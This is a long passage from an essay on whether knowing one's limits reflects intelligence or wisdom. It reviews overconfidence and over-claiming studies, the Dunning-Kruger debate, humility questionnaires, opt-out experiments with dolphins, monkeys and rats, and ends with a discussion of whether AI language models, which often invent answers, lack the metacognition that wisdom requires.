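A quicker method is to ask people after a test how many questions they think they got right, then subtract the number they actually got right. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) gave about 300 people six trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second). On average, people got 2.8 right and thought they had got 4.4 right. On six problems about numbers and risk, the average score and estimate were both 3.3.

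Subtracting people's actual scores from their estimated scores doesn't separate awareness from ability. If everyone guessed 4 out of 6 regardless of how they did, those who got 1 right would be overconfident by 3, and those who got all 6 right would be underconfident by 2. Weaker performers would look more overconfident than stronger ones, though nobody had shown any insight. A single estimate also can't show discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones.

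Binnendyk and Pennycook tried to take ability out of the measurement by designing a task that hardly anyone is good at. People saw ten distorted images, each for a fraction of a second, and chose between two descriptions of each, such as "chimpanzee" and "baseball player". They got about 5.9 right, compared with 5 expected from guessing, and those who gave higher estimates of their scores did not score higher. A high estimate therefore showed a readiness to believe one had done well without good reason. People with higher estimates were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories (r = 0.34) and worse at judging whether news headlines were true (r = −0.28).

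This method neatly separates overconfidence from skill, but it tests only one kind of awareness. Almost the only thing people can know about their performance is that they were guessing, so the best answer for most of them is close to zero. Someone who said zero because she always expects to fail would look as self-aware as someone who noticed that she couldn't make out the pictures.

Over-claiming tests detect when people claim to know things that don't exist. Binnendyk and Pennycook used a list of 15 names and terms, three of them invented, including a "Queen Alberta". The standard accuracy score is the share of real items a person claims to know minus the share of invented ones. A well-read woman who recognises 10 of the 12 real items and claims to know one invented item scores 0.50 (0.83 − 0.33), while a man who recognises 4 real items and claims no invented ones scores 0.33. She gets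 the higher score even though only she claimed to know something that doesn't exist.

Counting only the claims about invented items separates awareness of limits from ability better than the accuracy score does. The accuracy score correlated at 0.20 with performance on the trick questions and 0.24 with performance on the number problems. For false claims alone, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10, neither clearly different from zero. But false claims are still ambiguous. Someone who claims to know of Queen Alberta might be confusing her with a real queen, or might be aware of their limits and bluffing to hide them.

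### Do humility questionnaires track performance?

Researchers have developed more than a dozen measures of intellectual humility, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they use questionnaires far more than any other kind. People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, for example that they appreciate being corrected. If such questionnaires measured awareness of limits, people with high scores should be less likely to claim to know things they don't, and better at judging whether their own answers are right.

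Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, compared their questionnaire with an over-claiming test taken by 980 adults. Open-mindedness, the part of the questionnaire that includes acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge, correlated with over-claiming at −0.16. The correlation was −0.09 for not caring how clever one looks, −0.04 for taking correction well, and 0.01 for being interested in unfamiliar ideas.

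Alfano and colleagues point out that open-mindedness predicted over-claiming better than any of the six personality traits they measured, but the correlation was −0.16, so the two share less than 3 per cent of their variance. Open-mindedness correlated much more strongly with two measures of social desirability (0.33 and 0.37), so some people may be inflating their answers, as on wisdom questionnaires.

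One way to check the questionnaire is to ask participants' friends and relatives. Alfano and colleagues asked people who knew 89 of the participants to rate them, and these ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.34 for open-mindedness and 0.47 for modesty. The participants rated themselves as somewhat more open-minded than the others did (5.78 against 5.44 out of 7). So the questionnaire measures something that other people can see, though that is more likely to be how someone takes criticism than how accurately she judges herself.

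Another questionnaire, by Mark Leary and colleagues, asks more directly whether people accept that their opinions could be wrong, but it has done no better. Alfano and colleagues report that an earlier study found no link between its scores and over-claiming. Binnendyk and Pennycook found correlations of −0.08 with people's estimates on the distorted images, −0.03 with overconfidence on the trick questions and −0.12 with overconfidence on the number problems. Short tests give noisy scores, which make correlations look smaller than they are. But even if we correct the largest of the three for noise, using the reliabilities that Binnendyk and Pennycook report, it rises only to about −0.18:

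−0.12 ÷ √(0.52 × 0.85) ≈ −0.18

In a 2023 preprint, *Intellectual humility questionnaires fail to predict metacognitive skill*, the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues argue that people who describe themselves as humble are not reliably better calibrated. They later retitled the paper to call this a "metacognitive blind spot" in the measurement of humility.

Other findings are more favourable. The encyclopedia cites studies in which humbler people overestimated their knowledge less and over-claimed less. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, examined whether humble people are merely cautious and call more headlines false, whether or not they are, and found no such bias. The humbler participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones and had more insight into their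 own answers. People who are better at a task usually spot their mistakes more easily, so the greater insight is evidence about humility only to the extent that the measure of insight adjusts for skill at judging headlines.

These results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Humility might go with better discrimination but not with lower overall confidence, so it would show up in some tests and not others. Still, humility scores correlate too weakly with over-claiming and overconfidence for a high score to show that a person knows her limits. The questionnaires mostly cover attitudes, such as welcoming correction, and a person can sincerely welcome correction without noticing when she needs it. They are also subject to a version of the modesty paradox in wisdom questionnaires, because someone who misjudges what she knows may well misjudge how humble she is.

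### One ability or several?

If metacognitive efficiency is a single ability, a person who can tell when she has miscounted dots should also be able to tell when she has misremembered a word. Most earlier studies found that people's efficiency, or a similar measure, on one kind of task did not correlate significantly with the same measure on another. But many had only 23 to 52 participants, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

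Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 young adults in Grenoble on four tasks, each with 40 two-option questions. Participants had to remember which words had appeared together, answer general knowledge questions, judge which circle had more dots, and add up the numbers in a string such as 7A5N2 while remembering the letters (the answer is 14AN). They rated their confidence in each answer after giving it.

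People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.39. For efficiency, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were clearly above zero. The exception was the correlation of 0.28 between remembering words and judging dots, which could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.03 to 0.60. The highest correlation, 0.69, was between general knowledge and judging dots. Shared ability can't easily explain this correlation, because people who did well on one of those tasks were no more likely to do well on the other (r = −0.08).

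The evidence is less solid than these figures suggest. Forty questions are too few for a good estimate of one person's efficiency, so Mazancieux and colleagues used a statistical model that draws on the whole group's data to estimate each person's score. When they calculated each person's efficiency separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two remained significant. Simulations suggested that the group model is more accurate with so few questions. But they switched to it from their preregistered analysis after collecting the data, and they say the result needs repeating with more questions.

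Even the higher figures leave room for differences between tasks, since squaring them shows that efficiency on one task accounts for between 8 and 48 per cent of the variation on another. Mazancieux and colleagues also cite a study in which damage to the front of the brain impaired people's insight into what they had seen but not into what they remembered. People probably have some general skill at judging their own answers, along with skills specific to particular tasks.

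Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the general skill may be the ability to judge how hard a question is. Most people would agree that 50 dots are hard to tell from 52, or that an obscure actor is harder to name than a famous one. They would agree much less about which pairs of unrelated words are hard to remember, which might be why efficiency on that task was less closely related to efficiency on the dots. If they are right, people can do well on these tests partly by knowing what is hard for everybody, which requires little self-knowledge.

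## Do more intelligent people know their limits better?

The Dunning-Kruger effect, named after Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), is the finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. A popular saying gives a loose version of it: stupid people are too stupid to know they are stupid. If the saying were true, awareness of limits would be a good sign of intelligence, because hardly anybody unintelligent would have it.

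### The bottom quarter

Kruger and Dunning gave students at Cornell University a test and then asked them to rank themselves against their classmates. In the first of their four studies, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored well if they agreed with professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, which means that they did better than only about 12 per cent of the group. They thought they were at the 58th. The other three tests gave similar results:

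| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's rank | Their guess | Top quarter's rank | Their guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that unskilled people carry a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and, for the same reason, won't notice. Plato's Socrates argued that only a doctor could expose a quack. If Kruger and Dunning are right, the quack can't tell that he is one either.

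Kruger and Dunning explain differently why the top students underestimated their rank. In the grammar test these students judged their own scores almost exactly, guessing an average of 16.9 out of 20 when the true average was 16.4, but they seem to have assumed that their classmates had found the test just as easy. After marking five classmates' tests, they raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom students marked the same range of tests but did not lower their estimates. They were also worse at marking, as their marks correlated with the true scores at 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the top students.

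The fourth study tested whether training could improve how well students judged their own performance. Students were given ten puzzles, each with four cards and a rule, such as that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. They had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to test such rules, while the rest did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Trained students in the bottom quarter marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately and lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0. Untrained students in the bottom quarter marked only 3.5 accurately and raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

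This is good evidence that people who don't know a method can miss their own mistakes. It is weaker evidence that unskilled people are generally bad at judging themselves, because the training taught the students how to work out the answers, and anyone with the answers can mark a test. The untrained students marked fewer answers accurately than the five or so they would have got right by tossing a coin. Ignorance alone doesn't explain that. They had probably followed a wrong method and trusted it.

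These studies also didn't compare intelligent people with unintelligent ones. A student in the bottom quarter of a Cornell class at grammar may well be more intelligent than most people. Kruger and Dunning also point out that people don't overrate themselves at everything. Most of us know we can't translate Slovenian proverbs, because we have no idea where to start, and a basketball coach can understand the game perfectly and know he can't dunk. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning Kruger Fame* (2024), Dunning says the effect is "not about general stupidity" and affects everyone sooner or later.

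### When everyone guesses alike

Critics object that the same pattern would appear even if skilled and unskilled people had equally good insight into their own ability. Unless two measures are perfectly correlated, people with extreme scores on one will on average have less extreme scores on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students who do extremely well in a midterm and then, on average, somewhat less well in the final, although they have not become less able. People's guesses about their rank correlate only weakly with their real rank, so those at the very bottom and the very top will both tend to place themselves nearer the middle.

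Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They replied that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters about equally wrong, whereas the bottom quarter was nearly four times further out. But people also tend to rate themselves above average, and the two tendencies together can produce the lopsided pattern. Suppose that everybody, whatever their skill, guesses their percentile by the same rule:

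guess = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

People are optimistic, since their average estimate is 65 and the true average is 50. The 0.2 means they have only a faint idea of where they stand.

| Quarter | True percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Third | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Second | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The bottom quarter's guess is off by three times as much as the top quarter's, and is almost the same as the guess Kruger and Dunning found for jokes. Yet nobody in the example has better insight than anyone else. The top quarter looks more accurate because an optimistic guess is closer to the truth for them.

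In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) report a study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid and rated their own knowledge out of ten. The bottom quarter got around 35 per cent of the questions right and the top quarter around 55 per cent, but people at every level rated themselves about seven on average. Subtracting scores from ratings made the least knowledgeable look the most overconfident, even though the ratings were unrelated to knowledge. But when the visitors said how sure they were of each answer, the worst scorers were considerably less certain than the best.

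Luck makes the problem worse if researchers use the same test to rank people and to check their guesses. A student of middling ability who has a bad day will land in the bottom quarter, and her sensible opinion of herself will look inflated. Researchers can prevent this by ranking people on a separate test, but that doesn't remove the regression that comes from people's vague ideas of how they did.

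A better test looks for something that the dual burden predicts and regression to the mean doesn't. If ability helps people judge themselves, self-estimates should follow real ability more closely among more able people. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) defines the effect this way. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) looked for this pattern in 929 people who estimated their own intelligence and took Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. The errors in their self-estimates did not differ significantly in size between the less and the more intelligent.

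Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argued that this result might come from how they converted people's self-ratings to another scale. The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, used Hiller's preferred conversion in a new analysis and again found no evidence for the hypothesis. Later work along these lines has found only a little real misjudgment among poor performers. Gignac (2024), in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, calls the effect a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population".

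### Dunning's reply

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answered an article that two of the critics, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, had written for *The Psychologist*. He cites a study that still found the effect, though somewhat smaller, when it ranked economics students by their earlier grades instead of their scores on the exam they were estimating. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), McIntosh and Della Sala respond that they never disputed the pattern, only the claim that it shows a special lack of insight among poor performers. They argue that regression occurs even between two things that can be measured precisely, such as height and weight.

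Dunning's best statistical evidence comes from Jansen and colleagues, who gave logic or grammar quizzes to more than 3,500 people in each of two studies and compared mathematical models of their self-estimates. The model that fitted best assumed that poor performers were worse at judging whether their answers were right. McIntosh and Della Sala accept this result but say that the assumption improved the fit only slightly. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the models with and without the assumption looked the same. So there may be a dual burden, but it accounts for very little of the pattern Kruger and Dunning found.

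He also describes 95 medical students who were learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, only three realised it. This alone doesn't show that the 36 had less insight than the other 59, who would have been right even if all 95 had simply assumed that they had passed. Stronger evidence came when the students watched a video of their own performance and 19 of the 36 still did not see that they had failed. Those 19 had now seen what they did, so they presumably didn't know well enough what they should have done.

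McIntosh and Della Sala grant that following a wrong rule can make people truly overconfident, as Dunning and his colleagues argue. Dunning's group asked people how much £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5 per cent compound interest. The answer is £265 (100 × 1.05²⁰), but some people add £5 a year and confidently say £200. Others have no theory about it and realise that they don't know. A wrong rule would also explain the card puzzles, where students judged their own answers less accurately than chance. But the overconfidence in these cases comes from a particular false belief, which an intelligent person can also hold.

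Dunning adds that the effect is real whatever causes it. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics course, those who got a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. But these expectations were only two grade steps apart, and the actual grades were much further apart. The students may all have guessed something near a B, in which case the better ones had little more insight than the worse.

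### Confidence in each answer

To find out whether less able people monitor themselves less well, researchers have to ask about individual answers. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) did this in *Skill and self-knowledge*, a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. They tested 151 current and former university students, most of them from Edinburgh, on puzzles like those in Raven's matrices, each with two possible answers. Scores on 48 puzzles measured the participants' skill. On another 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated how well they had done.

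The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared as usual. Skill correlated at −0.57 with how much students overestimated their rank. The confidence ratings allowed the researchers to examine what lay behind it:

| What they measured | Correlation with skill | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones) | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (the same, allowing for performance) | −0.12 | −0.28 to 0.05 |
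| Average confidence | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.51 |

Less skilled students were worse at telling which of their answers were wrong, as Kruger and Dunning had said. But they had less information, and they used it about as efficiently as anybody else. They were also less confident than skilled students. McIntosh and colleagues modelled how skill affects overestimation and found that people's scores accounted for the effect, while differences in how well people monitored their own performance either had no effect or slightly reduced it.

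These results count strongly against the dual burden as an explanation for the pattern, but McIntosh and colleagues go a little too far in defending the weakest students' confidence. Those students did barely better than chance. They were less confident than better performers, but their average confidence was still about 2.3, not far below the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriate because the best students were about equally confident on the puzzles they got wrong. But a good student who makes a mistake has often worked out part of the puzzle, and so has some reason for confidence, whereas someone who is nearly guessing has very little.

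In a newer study of Covid scepticism, McIntosh and colleagues tested 537 British adults on biology and probability in January 2022 and had them rate their confidence in each answer. People who were more sceptical about vaccines knew less, but they were also less confident in their answers. That contradicts the picture of sceptics as ignorant but unusually sure of their knowledge. The same caution applies here, because the test didn't allow the researchers to calculate sensitivity or efficiency, so the study doesn't show how well sceptics could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

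Whether able people know their limits better therefore depends on what one wants to know. A patient wants a surgeon who can tell when an operation is going wrong, and skill helps with this because it gives the surgeon more information to judge by. But efficiency is the relevant measure of whether brilliant people have a better capacity for self-criticism, and the best puzzle-solvers among these students had no advantage in it.

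### Intelligence as a whole

Puzzles like these are only one part of an intelligence test. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* (Palmer, David and Fleming, 2014) used a shortened version of the Wechsler scale, which includes arithmetic and general information. The participants, Londoners aged 18 to 84, also tried to spot which of two brief displays contained a brighter pattern and to remember which words they had seen on a list. The correlation between IQ and metacognitive efficiency was 0.12 for spotting patterns and 0.11 for remembering words. Neither correlation was significant, but they were based on only 33 and 27 people respectively. The true correlation for patterns could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.44, so the study rules out only a strong connection.

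Palmer and colleagues found a clearer relationship with memory. People who recalled more of a story half an hour after hearing it were more efficient at judging their memory for words (r = 0.59, in 27 people). Story recall had no significant relation to how efficiently they judged their performance at spotting patterns. Insight into one's memory may therefore go with a good memory more than with general intelligence.

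Studies of metacognition in the wider sense, including planning and checking one's work, find a connection with intelligence. Pooled results from well over a hundred samples show that the connection is weak and that its size depends on how metacognition is measured. Some researchers use questionnaires about study habits, others watch how people go about a task, and others compare people's judgments with their results. Metacognition also helps predict academic performance even when researchers control for intelligence. These findings fit Marcel Veenman's third possibility, that metacognition and intelligence overlap but neither contains the other.

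People are also not very good at judging their own intelligence. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, combined results from 115 samples with 36,833 people and found a correlation of 0.30 between self-estimated and tested intelligence. If both follow a bell curve, about 60 out of 100 people with above-average IQs will give themselves a higher estimate than the average person does, compared with 50 if they guessed at random. People judged their numerical ability better than their verbal, spatial or general ability, perhaps because children get clear feedback at school on their arithmetic. Students also judged themselves more accurately than the general population did.

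This correlation limits what we can learn about a person's intelligence from her own opinion of it. People who say they aren't very bright are, on average, slightly less intelligent than people who say they are. The correlation doesn't show whether people overestimate themselves, because it would be the same if everyone added 20 points to their estimate of their own IQ. It also doesn't show whether more intelligent people judge themselves more accurately.

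### Humble people

Intellectual humility is just as loosely related to intelligence. *Links between intellectual humility and acquiring knowledge* (Krumrei-Mancuso, Haggard and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies with 1,189 people. Humbler people had more general knowledge and were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. But they did not score higher on cognitive ability, and their college grades were slightly lower. They also underestimated their own ability.

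Humble people may simply give modest answers to any question about themselves, which would explain some of these results. They would look accurate on tests of overclaiming, such as whether they say they recognize invented names and events, and inaccurate when asked how clever they are. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues suggest instead that the results differ because their several measures of humility capture different things. Neither explanation accounts for why humbler people knew more. They were also more curious and more interested in learning for its own sake, which may be how they came to know more. Or learning a lot about the world may make people humbler about what they don't know.

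Other researchers have linked humility to ability. *The psychological roots of intellectual humility* (Zmigrod et al., 2019) concluded that intelligence and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking, each play a part in humility. *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility* (Bowes, 2019) reviews this research and describes the correlation between humility and fluid intelligence as moderate. Another study in the review found that humbler people did slightly better on trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball, though doing well on these may depend on humility itself as much as on intelligence.

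Bowes also tested whether people low in humility overrate their abilities, and found little consistent evidence of this among 573 adults. This agrees with other studies, which found weak correlations between humility questionnaires and overconfidence. The connection between humility scores and intelligence therefore can't settle whether intelligent people know their limits.

### Able people with blind spots

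Intelligence may help least when the limit is a bias in one's own thinking. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported two studies of the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see biases more in other people's thinking than in one's own. They described well-known biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked participants how prone they and other people were to each one. Participants thought others were more prone to most of the biases. Those with higher cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot, and if anything had a larger one.

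Ability helps with some reasoning problems, so an able person might be right to think she is less biased than most. But people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so an even-handed opinion of one's own thinking was not a sign of thinking well. It was not a sign of high ability either, which fits Stanovich's distinction between the efficiency that IQ tests measure and the habit of questioning one's own conclusions. Biases may also be hard for anyone to observe at work. Someone who looks for prejudice in her own mind will find only reasons for her views, and those reasons are likely to be fairly good if she is clever.

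Expertise can also lead people to overestimate what they know in other fields. In the interview in Conversable Economist, Dunning says that someone can be incredibly intelligent in one area and have no expertise in another. He and a philosopher friend call it "epistemic trespassing" when such people enter other experts' territory and think they know just as much. He saw a lot of this during the pandemic. The craftsmen in the *Apology* made the same mistake when they took their skill for wisdom about the most important things. These people may know their limits very well in their own field, where years of practice have shown them what a hard problem looks like, but they keep the confidence they gained there when they enter fields where they lack that experience.

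Tournament chess players have unusually little excuse for misjudging themselves, since each of them has a public rating that goes up when they win and down when they lose. In the Elo system that most federations use, the difference *D* between two players' ratings predicts the share of points that the stronger one will score:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player who thinks she is 100 points better than her rating expects to take 64 per cent of the points from opponents with the same rating, but she can see from her results that she takes only 50 per cent. The tournament players whom Son and Hausman mention were overconfident despite such feedback.

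Skill still seems to help in chess. Dunning lists tournament players among the groups in which the weaker members overrate themselves more, though regression could explain that too. Kruger and Dunning cite an older study in which experts were better than novices at predicting how many times they would need to look at a position before they could reproduce it. A strong player can therefore judge her memory for a position accurately and still be too optimistic about her next tournament. Playing chess well isn't the same as being intelligent, but if precise feedback on a single skill doesn't eliminate overconfidence, a high IQ probably won't either.

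### How much a correct "I don't know" reveals

When McIntosh and colleagues gave students puzzles, sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, correlated at 0.50 with skill on separate puzzles. If both follow a bell curve, a rough estimate is that 67 out of 100 people with above-average sensitivity will also be above average at solving the puzzles. Sensitivity is therefore a useful sign of skill, though it would be wrong for about one person in three. For metacognitive efficiency the figure is about 46, which in a study of this size is indistinguishable from the 50 we would expect by chance.

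Knowing one's limits is a useful sign of intelligence mainly because people use their knowledge of a subject to judge their own answers in it. The sign should therefore become less reliable the further we generalize beyond the task people judged themselves on. A student who correctly says which puzzles she failed to solve is probably good at puzzles. She is also somewhat more likely than average to do well on the rest of an IQ test, because people who are good at one part tend to be good at the others. But we can infer very little about her intelligence from her knowing that she has a bad temper or admitting that she is a poor judge of character.

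The figures come from university students, and Binet and Simon's patients suggest that the relationship would be stronger in a group that included people of much lower ability. Many limits surely take some intelligence to recognise, since a person has to understand a problem to some extent before she can see that it is too hard for her. Among people with that much intelligence, the evidence gives little reason to expect the cleverest to make the best use of what they know about themselves. A brilliant surgeon may fail to check whether an operation is going wrong, even though she should find it easier to tell than an average colleague would.

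## Can animals and machines know their limits without being wise?

Wise people usually have experience, good judgment and some concern for others as well as awareness of their limits, so it is hard to assess that awareness on its own. Animals and machines are useful test cases because they might be aware of their limits without having most of the other traits.

### The option to decline

An animal can't say how confident it is, so researchers use opt-out tasks. The animal faces easy and hard trials and earns food when it is right, but it can decline a trial in return for a smaller, certain reward or an easier trial. If it can tell when it is likely to fail, it should decline mostly hard trials. It should also do better on trials it chooses to take than on trials it has to take, because it will have declined some that it would have failed.

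In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues tested a bottlenosed dolphin called Natua. He had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle let him skip to an easier trial. Natua pressed it mostly when the tone was only slightly below 2,100 hertz, where he often made mistakes. He also slowed down and wavered between the paddles on these trials. People who did a similar task skipped much the same trials.

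Two years later, Smith's group had two rhesus monkeys judge whether a box on a computer screen held exactly 2,950 dots ("dense") or fewer ("sparse"). Like the dolphin, the monkeys declined to choose most often when they found it hardest to tell the difference. People who took the same test said they had declined because they felt unsure.

Rats also seem to know some of their limits. In an experiment that Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal published in 2007, rats heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing, but a rat could decline the test after hearing the noise and get three. The hardest noises lasted 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, on either side of the dividing line. Three rats declined the test more often after hard noises than after easy ones, and they classified the hard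 noises less accurately when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

In this experiment, a rat that picks at random is right half the time and gets three pellets on average (0.5 × 6 = 3), the same as for declining. A rat that cared only about the total amount of food would therefore gain nothing by declining, however unsure it was. The rats that declined apparently preferred a certain three pellets to a gamble on six. So how often an animal declines depends on its attitude to risk as well as on its awareness of its limits.

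### Has it only learned what pays badly?

Sceptics think an animal could do all this without knowing anything about itself. If a rat correctly classifies 95 per cent of 2-second noises but only 60 per cent of 3.62-second ones, the test yields an average of 5.7 pellets after the shorter noise and 3.6 after the longer one. The rat could simply learn that noises of middling length lead to less food, much as it might learn to avoid a feeder that is often empty.

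This could explain why the rats did better on tests they had chosen. A noise doesn't always seem the same length to the rat. When a 3.62-second noise seems longer than it is, the rat is more likely to misclassify it, and also more likely to decline the test, because the noise seems closer to those that bring the least reward. Smith believes that some animals monitor their own uncertainty, but in 2008 he and his colleagues showed in a computer simulation that simple learning of this kind could reproduce the rats' results.

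When an animal declines a memory test, the choice is harder to explain as avoidance of something that looks difficult. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment in which two rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four. On two-thirds of the trials they could first choose whether to take the test. They got a peanut for a right answer and an ordinary food pellet, which they liked less, for declining. Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice. They had to decide before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have been avoiding a set that looked difficult.

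Hampton also sometimes left out the first picture, and the monkeys then declined much more often. This is weaker evidence, because a monkey could notice that the screen had been blank without consulting its memory. A sceptic can also suggest that the monkeys remembered worse when distracted, and learned to decline after a distraction. But then they would be using something about their own condition to predict failure, which is part of what the sceptic denies.

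Smith and colleagues challenged the sceptics more directly in 2006 by preventing monkeys from telling which answers had earned rewards or penalties. The monkeys completed several trials before getting any feedback, and then received all their rewards before any penalties. One of the two monkeys still declined the difficult trials.

Michael Beran and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys boxes of dots to classify as sparse or dense. When the researchers rewarded a third response for boxes of middling density, the capuchins learned to use it. When the third response instead let them decline to classify a box, they hardly used it, although it would have been useful for the same boxes. If declining only required learning which boxes bring few rewards, it is hard to see why the capuchins found it so much harder. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more closely matched rewards, five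 of the six behaved the same way, but one learned to decline appropriately.

The evidence is therefore better for rhesus monkeys than for rats, though it comes from very few animals. But the deflationary reading can also apply to people. A surgeon may have learned from bad outcomes, rather than by examining his own mind, that a certain kind of bleeding is beyond him, and call for help whenever he sees it. He may differ from a rat that has merely learned to dislike middling noises mainly in how widely he can apply what he has learned. He can probably recognise that a leaking pipe at home is also beyond him, whereas the rat would have to start again with a new set of noises.

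### Nobody asks a rat for advice

If rats really do detect their own uncertainty, they also act on it, since they give up the chance of six pellets. In that respect they would do better than the surgeon who knows he needs help and doesn't call for it, yet hardly anyone would call them wise. Like the greedy manager who learned to own his limitations, they would show that recognising a limit and responding to it is not enough for wisdom.

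Ordinary language doesn't always deny wisdom to animals. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that people call even some animals practically wise, those that show foresight about their own lives. But these are creatures that provide for themselves, perhaps by storing food, and a rat that declines a noise test has shown much less than that.

The rat lacks wisdom partly because it doesn't have to judge its situation. Foote and Crystal decided that it could decline a test and what it would lose by declining. A surgeon has to work out whether anyone better is available, whether the patient can wait, and whether his own embarrassment should matter. If he is the only surgeon within a hundred miles, he may have to carry on even though he knows the operation is beyond his ability. The rat also recognizes only one narrow kind of limit. In Proust's terms, it may feel uncertain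 about a particular task, but it presumably has no beliefs about its abilities in general, let alone its character.

Even if animals and machines can know their limits without being wise, this knowledge could still be part of wisdom, and a person could still need it to be wise. Rats also have memories, but nobody infers from this that a person can be wise without memory.

People readily call an animal clever for doing something like what the rat does, but that is weak evidence that awareness of limits belongs with intelligence. They call animals clever for all sorts of single feats, such as opening a latch, and tend to reserve "wise" for a whole character or a serious decision. The rat's behavior does suggest that a simple form of the ability can exist without language, moral concern or much experience of life, so it can't depend on the qualities that most theories combine with it to make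 wisdom.

### Machines that are smart but not wise

AI researchers disagree about whether knowing one's limits belongs to intelligence or to wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI has become smart without becoming wise, and that it particularly struggles with metacognition. Their co-author Igor Grossmann is the psychologist who developed the wise-reasoning tests.

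Johnson and colleagues write that "if we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom", because every problem would have a correct answer and the information needed to find it. Real problems are often intractable. A person may have to choose between values she can't measure on a common scale, be unable to list the possible outcomes, or face a situation far outside her experience. She then relies on rules of thumb, such as putting family first, and on stories about how things might turn out. Johnson and colleagues call these object-level strategies, borrowing Nelson and Narens's distinction between the object-level and the meta-level.

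Such strategies can conflict. Johnson and colleagues imagine Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both good rules, but here they lead to different decisions. Daphne needs metacognition to find out what information she is missing, decide which rule to follow, and check that the result isn't absurd. She is almost the opposite of the brilliant surgeon who never calls for help. The two may be equally intelligent, but it is natural to say that only Daphne is wise.

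Johnson and colleagues think machines are more like the surgeon. They cite research showing that language models, the systems behind chatbots, often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and struggle to understand their own goals and capabilities and the strength of their evidence. They were writing in 2024 and 2025, and some newer models admit ignorance far more often. But awareness of limits is only one of the six metacognitive processes they list, so a machine that always admitted ignorance at the right moment might still lack the other five: deferring to experts, imagining how events might unfold, noticing what is distinctive about a situation, seeking other perspectives and balancing people's interests.

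Their theory also doesn't easily explain why making up a fact is a failure of *wisdom*. A minor poet's birth year is the sort of thing one finds in a textbook. Johnson and colleagues could answer that the question is intractable for a system that has never come across the answer, since their list of intractable problems includes those beyond a person's available data. But then a hard puzzle in an intelligence test would be intractable for anyone who can't solve it, and people would need wisdom for every exam question that was too difficult for them.

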